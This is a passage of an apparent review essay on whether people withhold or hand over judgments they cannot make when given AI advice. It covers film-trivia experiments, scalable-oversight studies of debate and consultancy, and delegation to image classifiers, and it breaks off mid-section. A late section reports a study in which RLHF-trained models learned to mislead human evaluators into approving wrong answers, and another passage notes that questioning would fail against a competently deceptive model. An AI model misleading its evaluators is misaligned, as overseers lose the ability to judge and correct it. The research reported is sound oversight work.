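Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details so minor that few people would have written about them online, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix" and what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They chose these details because a model trained mostly on online text was likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, did so almost every time. Its answers to the pirate ship question included a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, but the correct answer is a sea monster or a griffin.

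If the AI had been reliable, a fall in "I don't know" answers would have been hard to interpret, because people might have had good reason to answer, as they would after looking up a capital city in an atlas. When the advice is nearly always wrong, people know no more after reading it than before, so those who then answer instead of saying "I don't know" have deferred to the AI and gained nothing.

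The researchers removed the benefit of delegating by picking questions the model would fail, but participants did not know this and still had reasons to expect a benefit. When the researchers put the six questions to newer models in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five, according to the paper's answer key. A participant used to systems like these had some reason to trust an unnamed chatbot on a film question. The experiments can therefore show that advice stops people from withholding an answer when they should, but not that their trust was careless.

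### How often people withheld

In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model. It failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b and all later studies the researchers instead showed one of three recorded answers from the model, chosen at random for each question. Studies 2 to 4 added money for half of the participants. In Study 4, the advice appeared beside every question without participants asking for it.

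| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | 812 in all | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 in all | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
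| 4 | 853 in all | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all six questions, so any answer that was neither right nor withheld was wrong. In Study 3, without money at stake, AI advice raised the share of wrong answers from 41% to 88%. Withholding fell by 30 points and right answers fell by 17, so the advice replaced some right answers as well as some "I don't know" responses.

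The AI groups' scores suggest that most people copied most of the time. Of the 18 recorded answers, one (a green turtle) is acceptable by the answer key, and another (white football shirts with blue trim) is partly acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would have been right on 6% to 11% of the questions, depending on how the researchers marked the shirts. Without money at stake, the AI groups were right on 7% to 11%.

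Marcoccia and colleagues write that "merely having access" to AI nearly eliminated withholding, but the effect comes from reading an answer. In Study 2, participants without money at stake asked for advice on 5.4 of the 6 questions on average, and in Study 4 everybody saw the advice. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who could consult an AI system and don't.

People working without AI withheld answers least often in Study 2, the only study that asked them to rate their confidence after each question. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the rating encouraged guessing. With a confidence scale, people can type a guess and then mark it as doubtful, instead of having to decline or add a question mark to express doubt.

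News reports often combine results from these studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The figures for willingness to say "I don't know" come from Study 1b. The accuracy figures are averages over the participants in Studies 2 to 4 who had no money at stake. The confidence figures come from Study 2, where willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 17% to 1%. No single group of participants showed all three changes. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, presents the same combination as the result of one study.

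### Confidence and the cost of answering

Participants in Study 2 rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, people working alone averaged 29.6 and got 27.6% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. This fits Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people overrate their knowledge of facts much less than their understanding of mechanisms. People with AI advice averaged 75.9 in confidence and got 10.0% right.

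The other half of the participants in Study 2 earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for withholding. Because the gain and the loss are equal, the formula from the first section implies that a person should answer only if she is more than 50% sure.

| Study 2, money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Wrong | 45.5% | 80.9% |
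| Withheld | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Average confidence | 37.7 | 73.5 |
| Average payoff per question | −1.2 cents | −6.4 cents |

The average payoff per question was 10 × (0.334 − 0.455), or −1.2 cents, without AI and 10 × (0.173 − 0.809), or −6.4 cents, with AI. Over six questions, people lost an average of about 7 cents alone and 38 cents with advice, while withholding all six answers would have lost them nothing.

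The two groups lost money for different reasons. People working alone had an average confidence of 37.7 across all the questions, including those they withheld. Even if they had rated every withheld question at 0, their average on the questions they answered would have been only about 48. So they gave at least some answers they thought were more likely wrong than right. They had a fair sense of their limits but did not fully act on it. Perhaps they enjoyed guessing more than leaving a blank, or felt they were being paid to answer.

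People with AI advice acted on their confidence, which at 73.5 was well above the break-even point. Their mistake was believing the answers. If their confidence had been accurate, answering would have earned them about 4.7 cents a question.

To explain their results, Marcoccia and colleagues propose that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But a person whose threshold stays at 50% will also stop withholding if her confidence rises from 30% to 75%. To show that the threshold had moved, the researchers would need to show that people who were equally confident with and without AI answered more often with it. They do not report withholding by level of confidence. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which is based on an interview with Capraro, notes that the paper did not establish why people became more willing to answer.

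The advice cost people money by replacing right answers with wrong ones, as well as by making them say "I don't know" less often. In the staked half of Study 2, people with the advice earned 5.2 cents less per question than people without it. Giving a wrong answer instead of withholding one loses 10 cents, and giving a wrong answer instead of a right one loses 20. On that accounting, about 1.9 cents of the gap came from answers people would otherwise have withheld and 3.2 cents from answers they would otherwise have got right. In Study 3, where people without AI withheld twice as often, 3.3 cents came from answers otherwise withheld and 2.2 cents from answers otherwise right.

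### What money restored

Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that money would make people withhold more and that this effect would be weaker when AI advice was available. In Study 2, money did not reliably affect withholding, with or without AI. The researchers thought participants might have forgotten the payment rule, which they had seen only once, so Studies 3 and 4 repeated it beside every question.

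In Study 3, the reminders came with a rise in withholding from 32% to 41% among people working alone and from 2% to 8% among people with AI. These increases of 9 and 6 points were too close to distinguish. In Study 4, the increases were 5 points for people working alone and 6 for people with AI. None of the three studies showed signs that AI blunted the effect of money. Relative to their starting rate, people with AI responded to it more.

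In Study 3, AI advice reduced withholding by 30 percentage points, and putting money at stake raised it by only 6. People with both AI advice and money at stake withheld on 8% of the questions, compared with 32% for people who had neither.

Money also made people consult the AI less, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points, though it stayed well below that of people working without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to do so. The evidence for that is weak because the researchers did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere. Someone who stopped trusting the chatbot and searched for pictures of the film would raise the accuracy figures without using their own judgment.

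Participants could win or lose at most 60 cents. That was more than the basic payment of £0.30 for the whole task, but stakes this small can't show what people would do if a wrong answer could harm a patient or get them fired.

### Other explanations for the drop

Some of the withholding without AI may have had little to do with people knowing their limits. People who want to finish a survey quickly will leave blanks or type nonsense if they have no help, which the paper counts as withholding. If they have AI advice, they will copy it, which the paper counts as answering. Money made people withhold more in Study 3, so at least part of the withholding there was probably deliberate, but the researchers do not report blanks and random typing separately from admissions of ignorance.

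Withholding was also not always the best choice. Someone who had never seen either film could reasonably guess the colour of a turtle, for which the answer key accepts "green", "brown" or "blue", or Monica's vehicle, for which it accepts "a car". Withholding often on such questions would show caution but not good judgment.

The effect may not be specific to AI. The Birchtree blog post *Validate those AI answers, people* points out that nobody in the study read equally wrong answers written by a person. Marcoccia and colleagues instead compare their results with earlier research, in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's. The comparison is loose, because someone who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* has no opinion about Monica's car to move from, and might well repeat a friend's answer.

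The recorded advice was at least a sentence long and often included extra details, but it gave no reasoning for its answers. One version claimed that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* has a birthmark shaped like a pentagram, when it is actually shaped like Mexico. Someone who remembered the film could have caught that error. Since the advice included no reasoning, the experiments can't show whether seeing it would have made people withhold an answer more or less often.

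The largest gap is the lack of a test with an AI that is mostly right, which Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge. If a chatbot got five of the six questions right, copying every answer under the Study 2 payments would earn 6.7 cents a question, so it would make sense for people to withhold less often. A study of such a chatbot would need to mix questions it gets right with questions it gets wrong, and check whether people still withhold on the ones it gets wrong.

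The paper has not been peer reviewed, according to IBM's article. Study 1b directly replicates Study 1a, but the same team ran both, and no independent team appears to have repeated the work.

### Other studies with a way out

In 2015, psychologists at the University of Waterloo found the opposite effect. They asked about 100 people general knowledge questions, and those with internet access were about 5% more likely to say that they didn't know, according to Fortune (2015). Risko, in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, explains that participants had to report whether they thought they knew each answer. They were judging their own memory before any search, and not knowing was a reason to go and look. The participants with AI advice had already seen the advice when they answered. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that people's willingness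 to say "I don't know" may depend on whether they are asked before or after getting help.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a game with a smaller-scale version of Study 2's payments. A fictional AI called Marvin answered questions about capital cities that players were unlikely to know. Players gained a point if they relied on a right answer, lost a point if they relied on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they chose to look up the answer, a form of escalation.

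In a first version without scoring, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's replies. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when the wording sounded certain and when it was a plain statement, such as "The answer is". When the wording was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They were willing to decline an answer, but they based that choice on the wording. Most of the film advice was worded as plain statements, which may partly explain why so few people withheld judgment.

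In the scored version, players had 50 rounds with feedback. If Marvin sounded sure only when he was right, they made the correct choice 97% of the time. In another group he sounded sure of five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and players accepted these confident wrong answers 73% of the time. The paper calls this overreliance. But about two-thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were right, above the break-even point of one half, so a player who couldn't tell the good ones from the bad did well to accept them all. The researchers also left out the worst-scoring fifth of players to remove people who were not trying, which makes the remaining players look more skilful.

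Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people, mostly non-experts, to mark language models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or to say they were unsure. The questions ranged from sums and anagrams to graduate-level chemistry. In a separate survey, people could judge fairly well which questions were hard. The models made more mistakes as the questions got harder, but participants did not reject more answers, and they often marked wrong answers as correct.

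Easy additions and a fairly wide range of anagrams were the only tasks on which people seldom accepted wrong answers. Someone who could never unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg" can still check letter by letter whether "acknowledgements" fits, but can't check a chemical reaction that way. The main article shows that people's sense of difficulty did not lead them to reject answers, but it does not report how often they chose "unsure".

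Experiments differ in how much their instructions encourage people to withhold judgment. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, but the researchers asked them to try not to. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians were told to abstain when they lacked the expertise for a confident judgment, and they abstained more often as the difficulty rose. These physicians were experts who knew the field well enough to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The paper also warns that how often AI raters abstain does not show whether they abstain on the judgments they would likely get wrong. The film experiments have the same limitation, because the researchers counted how often people said "I don't know" but could not tell whether those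 people would otherwise have been wrong.

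## Experiments with non-experts overseeing stronger models

The film experiments gave people advice that was almost always wrong, whereas supervisors of AI systems usually have to find the errors in the output of a system that is right most of the time. Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for supervision that still works when a system knows more than the people supervising it.

Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a common way to study this question. Experimenters choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts must get correct answers from the model without expert help. The experimenters have the correct answers, so they can count the errors that the non-experts missed. Most of the models in the experiments below date from 2022 and 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The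 way people supervised them is more likely to still apply.

### Questioning a model about exams and stories

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first small trial of the design. Five people answered 100 exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Another five answered 100 questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with five minutes for each. Participants could question an Anthropic chatbot as they liked, then chose one of four answers and one of five confidence levels from 25% to 100%. They later answered other questions without the chatbot.

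The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Right, model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| Right, person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Average confidence, person alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence, person with model | 80% | 75% |
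| Calibration error, person alone | 6 | 17 |
| Calibration error, person with model | 12 | 7 |

Bowman and colleagues report results for four people per task, having removed one person from each group who did far better than the others without help. On the exam questions, the model raised people's confidence by 26 points and their accuracy by 18, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the stories, people were underconfident alone, and the model brought their confidence close to their accuracy. But participants saw the correct answer after every question, which could teach them how far to trust the model. Supervisors of a system that knows more than anyone else would not get that feedback.

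Participants could not decline to answer. Their closest option was to choose the lowest confidence level, 25%, which is the expected accuracy of a blind guess.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four people's answers to each question, giving more weight to the more confident ones. The combined confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The group was therefore nearly certain of about 16 of its 22 wrong answers. On the stories, it was nearly certain of about 11 of its 14 wrong answers. Referring only the less certain questions to an expert would have caught about a quarter of the errors. The combined vote multiplies people's probabilities as if they had judged independently, but all four had questioned the same model and could share its mistakes.

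The participants' notes show that they learned some sensible habits, such as trusting the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself. This lets a novice find signs of error without understanding the subject, but it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible false claims because they had few ways to check them.

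### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and suggest that part of the gain arose because people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with a right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. In a second set of data from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had raised people's scores, longer conversations might have ended in right answers more often.

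A rough calculation shows how much this rule could raise scores. Someone who knows the answers to 43 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 57 right, which is what participants scored alone. The model also scored 57% when asked the questions directly. If it is equally accurate on the 57 questions the person doesn't know, deferring to it on those adds about 33 right answers, for a total of 76. Participants using the model scored 75. The match is partly luck, because people usually fall somewhere between knowing an answer and guessing blindly, and the model is probably less accurate on questions people can't answer. But a gain of this size doesn't require anyone to catch the model in a mistake.

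The rule requires people to know what they know. Participants could do this to some extent, since their calibration error without the model was small, and so could the people who said they knew the answers to the entrance-exam problems. But the rule doesn't help with questions a person can't answer, where she accepts every error the model makes. Its benefit also shrinks as models improve, because a supervisor's corrections add nothing once the model gets right every question she can answer.

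The evidence that people used the rule is indirect. They probably talked longer about harder questions, so longer conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants there often asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story, so they were checking answers rather than just deferring to the model.

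### Four hard questions and a model that is usually right

For their own first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants would know anything about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to the paper's description of the method, though another passage names GPT-4. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time but not always.

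Participants first stated a probability for each option. Then they questioned the model, typically for several minutes, using tips from the notes of Bowman's participants, and stated their probabilities again. Half of them first read two arguments the model had generated, one for each option.

| | Before using the model | After using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right answer | 52% | 75% |
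| Probability given to the model's answer | 53% | 81% |
| Questions answered correctly | 55% | 71% |

The probabilities are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. People improved a great deal, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answer every time, reliably more than the 71% they achieved.

Each person saw one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (about 38%) answered it correctly. The overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had got right. They therefore corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers, but got about 100 questions wrong that they would have got right by accepting its answer.

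Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations after which the person answered correctly. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer this time and hadn't obviously contradicted itself later, so the person had no error to detect. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one broke the rules by looking the answer up, one already knew it, and six had learned nothing useful. In the other 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them. So about one person in five overcame the model's error by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues warn that questioning would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or holds a consistent but wrong view.

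People moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The average shifts would take someone from 50% to about 69% confidence in a wrong answer and 82% in a right one. The 75% threshold from the first section's examples falls between those averages, but many individual verdicts probably fell on the wrong side of it.

Participants also had some slight sense of their limits before they began. They were right on 60% of the questions where they said they were doing more than "just guessing", compared with 55% overall.

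Reading arguments for both options made people less inclined to follow the model. By the same conversion, the average shift would take someone from 50% to 74% confidence in the model's answer, compared with 83% without the arguments. People who read the arguments also did better on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for those who did not read them, but this gap could be chance, and a test of whether the arguments increased people's improvement found no effect. The earlier experiment with exam problems also gave only weak evidence that arguments for both sides help.

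The group without arguments had a better Brier score than the group with them (0.329 against 0.376). The Brier score averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to the group without arguments confidently deferring to a model that was right three times in four.

Participants could not withhold a verdict. They could put both options at 50% and say they were guessing, but the researchers counted an even split as wrong when measuring accuracy. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have declined the questions they were going to get wrong. The bonus didn't reward admitting doubt either. It depended on whether an AI that imitated a participant's questioning became at least ten points more accurate, and nobody's questioning achieved this.

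### Twenty minutes of online research

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them use the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-option questions in the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants stated a probability, read a long step-by-step answer from GPT-4 and stated their probability again. They then spent about 20 minutes searching online, without using AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

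One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, and GPT-4 explained that one word meant "cry" and the other "scream". Someone who knew no Lojban could look up both words and check whether the rest of the sentence was sound.

Participants who received no research questions were right 74% of the time, and those who received them 73%. Agreeing with GPT-4 throughout would have earned 75%. In the group without research questions, the probability that people gave to the right answer rose from about 53% at the start to about 63% after they read GPT-4's answer, and to about 79% after their research. (These figures convert averages that the paper reports as log-odds.)

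But doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues show this in charts without giving percentages. The increase appeared even among the second batch of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each question they got right. Confidence in right answers rose more, so the ratings may have separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. But a supervisor who approved answers above a fixed confidence level would probably have approved more wrong answers after the research.

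Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. The chemistry reader in the first section could make the same mistake, because the claims she could look up were true.

Confirming a claim should raise her confidence only if wrong answers contain a smaller share of true claims than right ones. Suppose that 95% of the claims in right answers check out, and 85% of those in wrong answers. If the system is right 75% of the time, one confirmed claim should raise her confidence from 75% to only about 77%. Checking is more useful if she looks for something that would make the answer false, such as a case where the reaction goes differently.

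The experiment doesn't establish how much harm GPT-4's answers did, because nobody was randomly assigned to research a question before seeing its answer. Ten other people worked without any AI answer and scored 73% on average, with a range of 50% to 90%. Two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Scores among those 106 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points compared with 12 for the ten, and clustered near 75%, the score for copying GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answer first may have helped weak researchers and hindered strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

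The research questions from GPT-4 didn't help. Experts judged that only 28 of the 72 questions attached to its 12 wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first batch of participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse than those who did not.

The researchers told participants that it was fine not to reach a conclusion, and they could leave the slider at 50%. For accuracy, the researchers counted this as half a right answer, the average score for a coin toss. That is fairer than counting it as wrong, but it gives participants no credit for recognising a question they would get wrong.

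### Judges of debates

Recchia's participants usually had only one AI's account. In debate, two experts who know the evidence argue for opposing answers, and a judge who lacks it decides between them. Each expert has a reason to expose the other's false or misleading claims.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the expert but doesn't hear anyone argue the other side.

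*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The experts could show short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both experts and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human experts.

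After each round, judges stated the probability that each answer was right and could either end the session or ask for another round. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had finally given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. With no extra rounds, a judge who says 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right. A judge who says 95% scores −0.07 if she is right and −4.3 if she is wrong, so she needs to be right about 78% of the time to do better on average. Judges had to give a probability even if they couldn't tell which answer was right, but in that case they would score better on average by saying 50% than by guessing confidently.

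| | Right | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 84% | 11 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 74% | 17 | −1.24 |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 16 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 80% | 17 | −1.16 |

Debates between people were the only setting in which judges scored higher than they would have by answering 50% at the start and stopping. In the other settings, judges picked the right answer at least 74% of the time, but they lost more points by being confident when wrong than they gained by being right. Part of the loss came from the penalty for extra rounds. But consultancies with a person averaged four rounds, so the penalty was no more than about 0.2, and without it the score would still have been slightly below −1, the score for answering 50%.

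Judges knew at the start that they could not tell which side was right. In 91% of the debates, their first probability was between 45% and 55%. Like the people in the film experiments, they moved from justified doubt to excessive confidence, even though they saw both sides and the scoring rewarded caution. In all four settings, they were overconfident when they gave a probability of 90% or more. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident in their verdict were right 88% of the time. A quarter of the mistakes in these debates came when the judge stopped after one round, before either expert could answer the other.

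Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained better calibration with language models as the experts. Their 21 human judges, who had gone through weeks of practice and selection, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no expert. Judges in debates were better calibrated than those in consultancies, and tended to be underconfident.

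Khan and colleagues then set aside every verdict with a confidence below 75%. In the debates that judges read without taking part, this kept 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the numbers for each 100 verdicts can be worked out and compared with Bowman's combined votes. (Bowman's figures set aside anything below the maximum confidence of 99%.)

| | Verdicts set aside | Errors among them | Errors among those kept |
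|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| Bowman and colleagues, story questions | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Khan and colleagues, debates | 35 | 8 | 4 |

The debate judges doubted about two-thirds of their wrong verdicts, but also about 27 of their right ones. Whether it helps to set the doubtful verdicts aside depends on what happens to them next. Under the first section's scoring, where a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, giving all 100 verdicts scores 52. Withholding the 35 doubtful ones scores 49, because the judges were right on about 77% of them, slightly above the break-even point of 75%. Referring those 35 to an expert who is right 95% of the time, and deducting 0.4 points for each referral, scores about 63. The judges' doubts were therefore useful for deciding when to ask an expert, but not for deciding when to withhold a verdict.

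This is the best evidence in these experiments that non-experts' confidence can indicate when they are wrong, but these judges were non-experts only in that they lacked access to a story, and anyone who saw the right passage could understand it. Khan and colleagues note that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story that made the wrong answer true. On the chemistry question, an opponent could point out the crowding around the carbon atom, but the reader would still have to decide whether it matters more than the reasons on the other side.

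Comparing debate with consultancy also overstates debate's advantage. A consultant that is wrong half the time gives the judge no reason to defer to it, but AI systems are usually right more often than that. Recchia and colleagues write that they know of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than people who consulted a frontier model that argued for its own preferred answer.

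*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people online who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. They judged factual claims about the disease after either a debate, in which they heard both sides, or a consultancy. Both groups judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate. Among sceptical judges who stayed wrong, confidence changed by similar amounts under both methods.

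### Evaluators of models trained on human approval

The judges in these experiments assessed a model's answers. Developers also use such assessments to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. If people can't tell when they are unable to judge an answer, the model learns from their mistaken approvals.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how well people evaluated a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On programming tasks, evaluators misjudged 31.3% of the outputs before RLHF and 45.7% after. They also accepted more of the wrong outputs, and RLHF had not made the model better at the tasks.

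After the training, evaluators on a question-answering task marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong programs that evaluators approved with 75% confidence. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a threshold like Khan's, which sets aside only verdicts below 75% confidence, would have missed both kinds of error.

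## Whether people hand over what they cannot judge: delegation, health advice and professional work

The judges in the oversight experiments could signal doubt by choosing a middling probability, but they had to judge every question themselves. In studies of delegation, people can pass a question on before answering. Whether they gain by doing so depends on p, their own chance of being right, and q, the other party's chance, both from the first section.

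### Passing pictures to an AI

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues told people how accurate the AI was, so the main thing left to misjudge was p. They later added two experiments from 2021 and published the work in *Information Systems Research* in 2022.

In the first experiment, online workers each sorted 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals into ten categories, earning 5 cents for every right answer. One group could also press a button that delegated the picture to GoogLeNet, an image classifier that got 77 of the 100 right. They did not see its answer, but they earned the same 5 cents if it was right.

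The researchers also calculated what would happen if the AI did the delegating, by pairing it afterwards with each of 146 people who had sorted all the pictures. GoogLeNet gives each category a score that can be read as the chance that the category is correct. The AI passed a picture to the person whenever its best score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Who sorted the pictures | Right |
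|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the pictures | 89.9% |

People scored 2.4 points higher when they could delegate pictures to the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone who had delegated every picture would have scored 77%. Working with people raised the AI's score by ten points because they were often right where its confidence was low, even though they were less accurate than the AI on average.

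Fügener and colleagues then compared how often people delegated each picture with how many people got it right when working alone. Among pictures that at least 70% of people got right, people delegated the harder ones more often. Among the 41 pictures that fewer than 70% got right, difficulty made almost no difference. According to the fitted line, people delegated about 18% of the time both for a picture that 20% of people got right and for one that 60% got right. If people had known which pictures they would get wrong and delegated those, the rates would have been about 80% and 40%.

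### Doubt, delegation and misplaced certainty

People might delegate badly because they don't know their limits, don't know a good rule for delegating, or don't want to use an AI. The second experiment, with 453 people, tried to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. Some also learned the rule of keeping only the pictures they rated 4. For others, the software enforced the rule by delegating every picture rated 1 to 3.

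| | No rule | Rule explained | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures delegated | 13.1% | 34.2% | 33.5% |
| Right | 74.8% | 76.7% | 77.5% |

People without the rule often kept pictures they doubted. Of the pictures they kept, they got 43% right when their certainty was 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4, so they had some sense of their limits. They also knew that the AI got 77% right on average, but they delegated only 13% of the pictures. People who learned the rule delegated more than twice as many, so reluctance to use an AI was not the main obstacle.

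Delegating more often raised scores by only two or three points, roughly to the level of the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to poor metaknowledge, meaning that people misjudged what they could do. Without the rule, average certainty was about 2.8 out of 4 both for pictures that one person in five could sort and for pictures that three in five could. Even with the rule explained, people kept about 40% of the harder pictures. Only one person in five could sort these pictures, so at least half of those who kept one were probably wrong about it. This can happen when a photograph contains several objects, which the researchers list as one source of difficulty. Someone who clearly recognises one object has no reason to doubt their answer, even if the correct label refers to another.

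The evidence doesn't quite show that people delegated hard pictures at random, as the researchers claim. Their analysis averages over everyone who saw a picture, so it could hide a dog breeder who sensibly kept the dogs and delegated the birds. The study also reports accuracy for each level of certainty, but those figures combine easy and hard pictures. Neither analysis shows whether individuals were more certain of their right answers than their wrong ones on the hard pictures.

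The rule was also crude, because it treated the AI's overall accuracy of 77% as its chance of being right on any picture. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the pictures they kept, as people without the rule were when they were certain, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the delegated ones. (The AI's figure would be higher if people overstated their certainty to avoid automatic delegation, as the researchers suspect some did.) Pictures that puzzle people seem to be harder for the AI too, so a person who is right on 68% of the pictures she rates 3 might do better to keep them. Someone deciding whether to escalate a question needs to know how well the expert does on questions of that kind, which an overall record may overstate.

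In the third experiment, some people saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every picture. They delegated 12.4% of the pictures, compared with 12.0% for people without feedback, and the two groups scored about the same. But this was a poor test, because scores in both groups had fallen to about 54%, which the researchers link to a wider decline in online participants' work during the pandemic. Half the people in each group delegated at most 1% of the pictures, although delegating all of them would have raised the average score by more than 20 points.

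The fourth experiment blurred the pictures, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%. People working alone were right 48% of the time. Those who could delegate to the AI were right 51% of the time, but they delegated fewer than 8% of the pictures. If the AI had instead delegated to people whenever its highest confidence score was below 50%, accuracy would have been about 63%. The AI's confidence scores were therefore still useful for deciding when to ask a person, even though the pictures were worse than those it was trained on.

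People in the photograph experiments delegated far less than those in the film experiments, who asked for AI advice on most questions. An animal in a photograph looks like something anyone can identify, but few people have any idea what vehicle a character drives in a film they haven't seen. This fits Kruger and Dunning's observation that people overestimate themselves when they know enough to produce an answer. The photograph experiments didn't show participants any reasoning, so we can't tell from them how reading an argument would have changed people's certainty.

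### Delegating to language models

The closest later work with language models is about how people judge q. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates for tournaments. In one part of the game, a moderator read progressively easier clues, and any player, human or AI, could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while an early wrong answer lost 5 and barred the whole team from answering that question.

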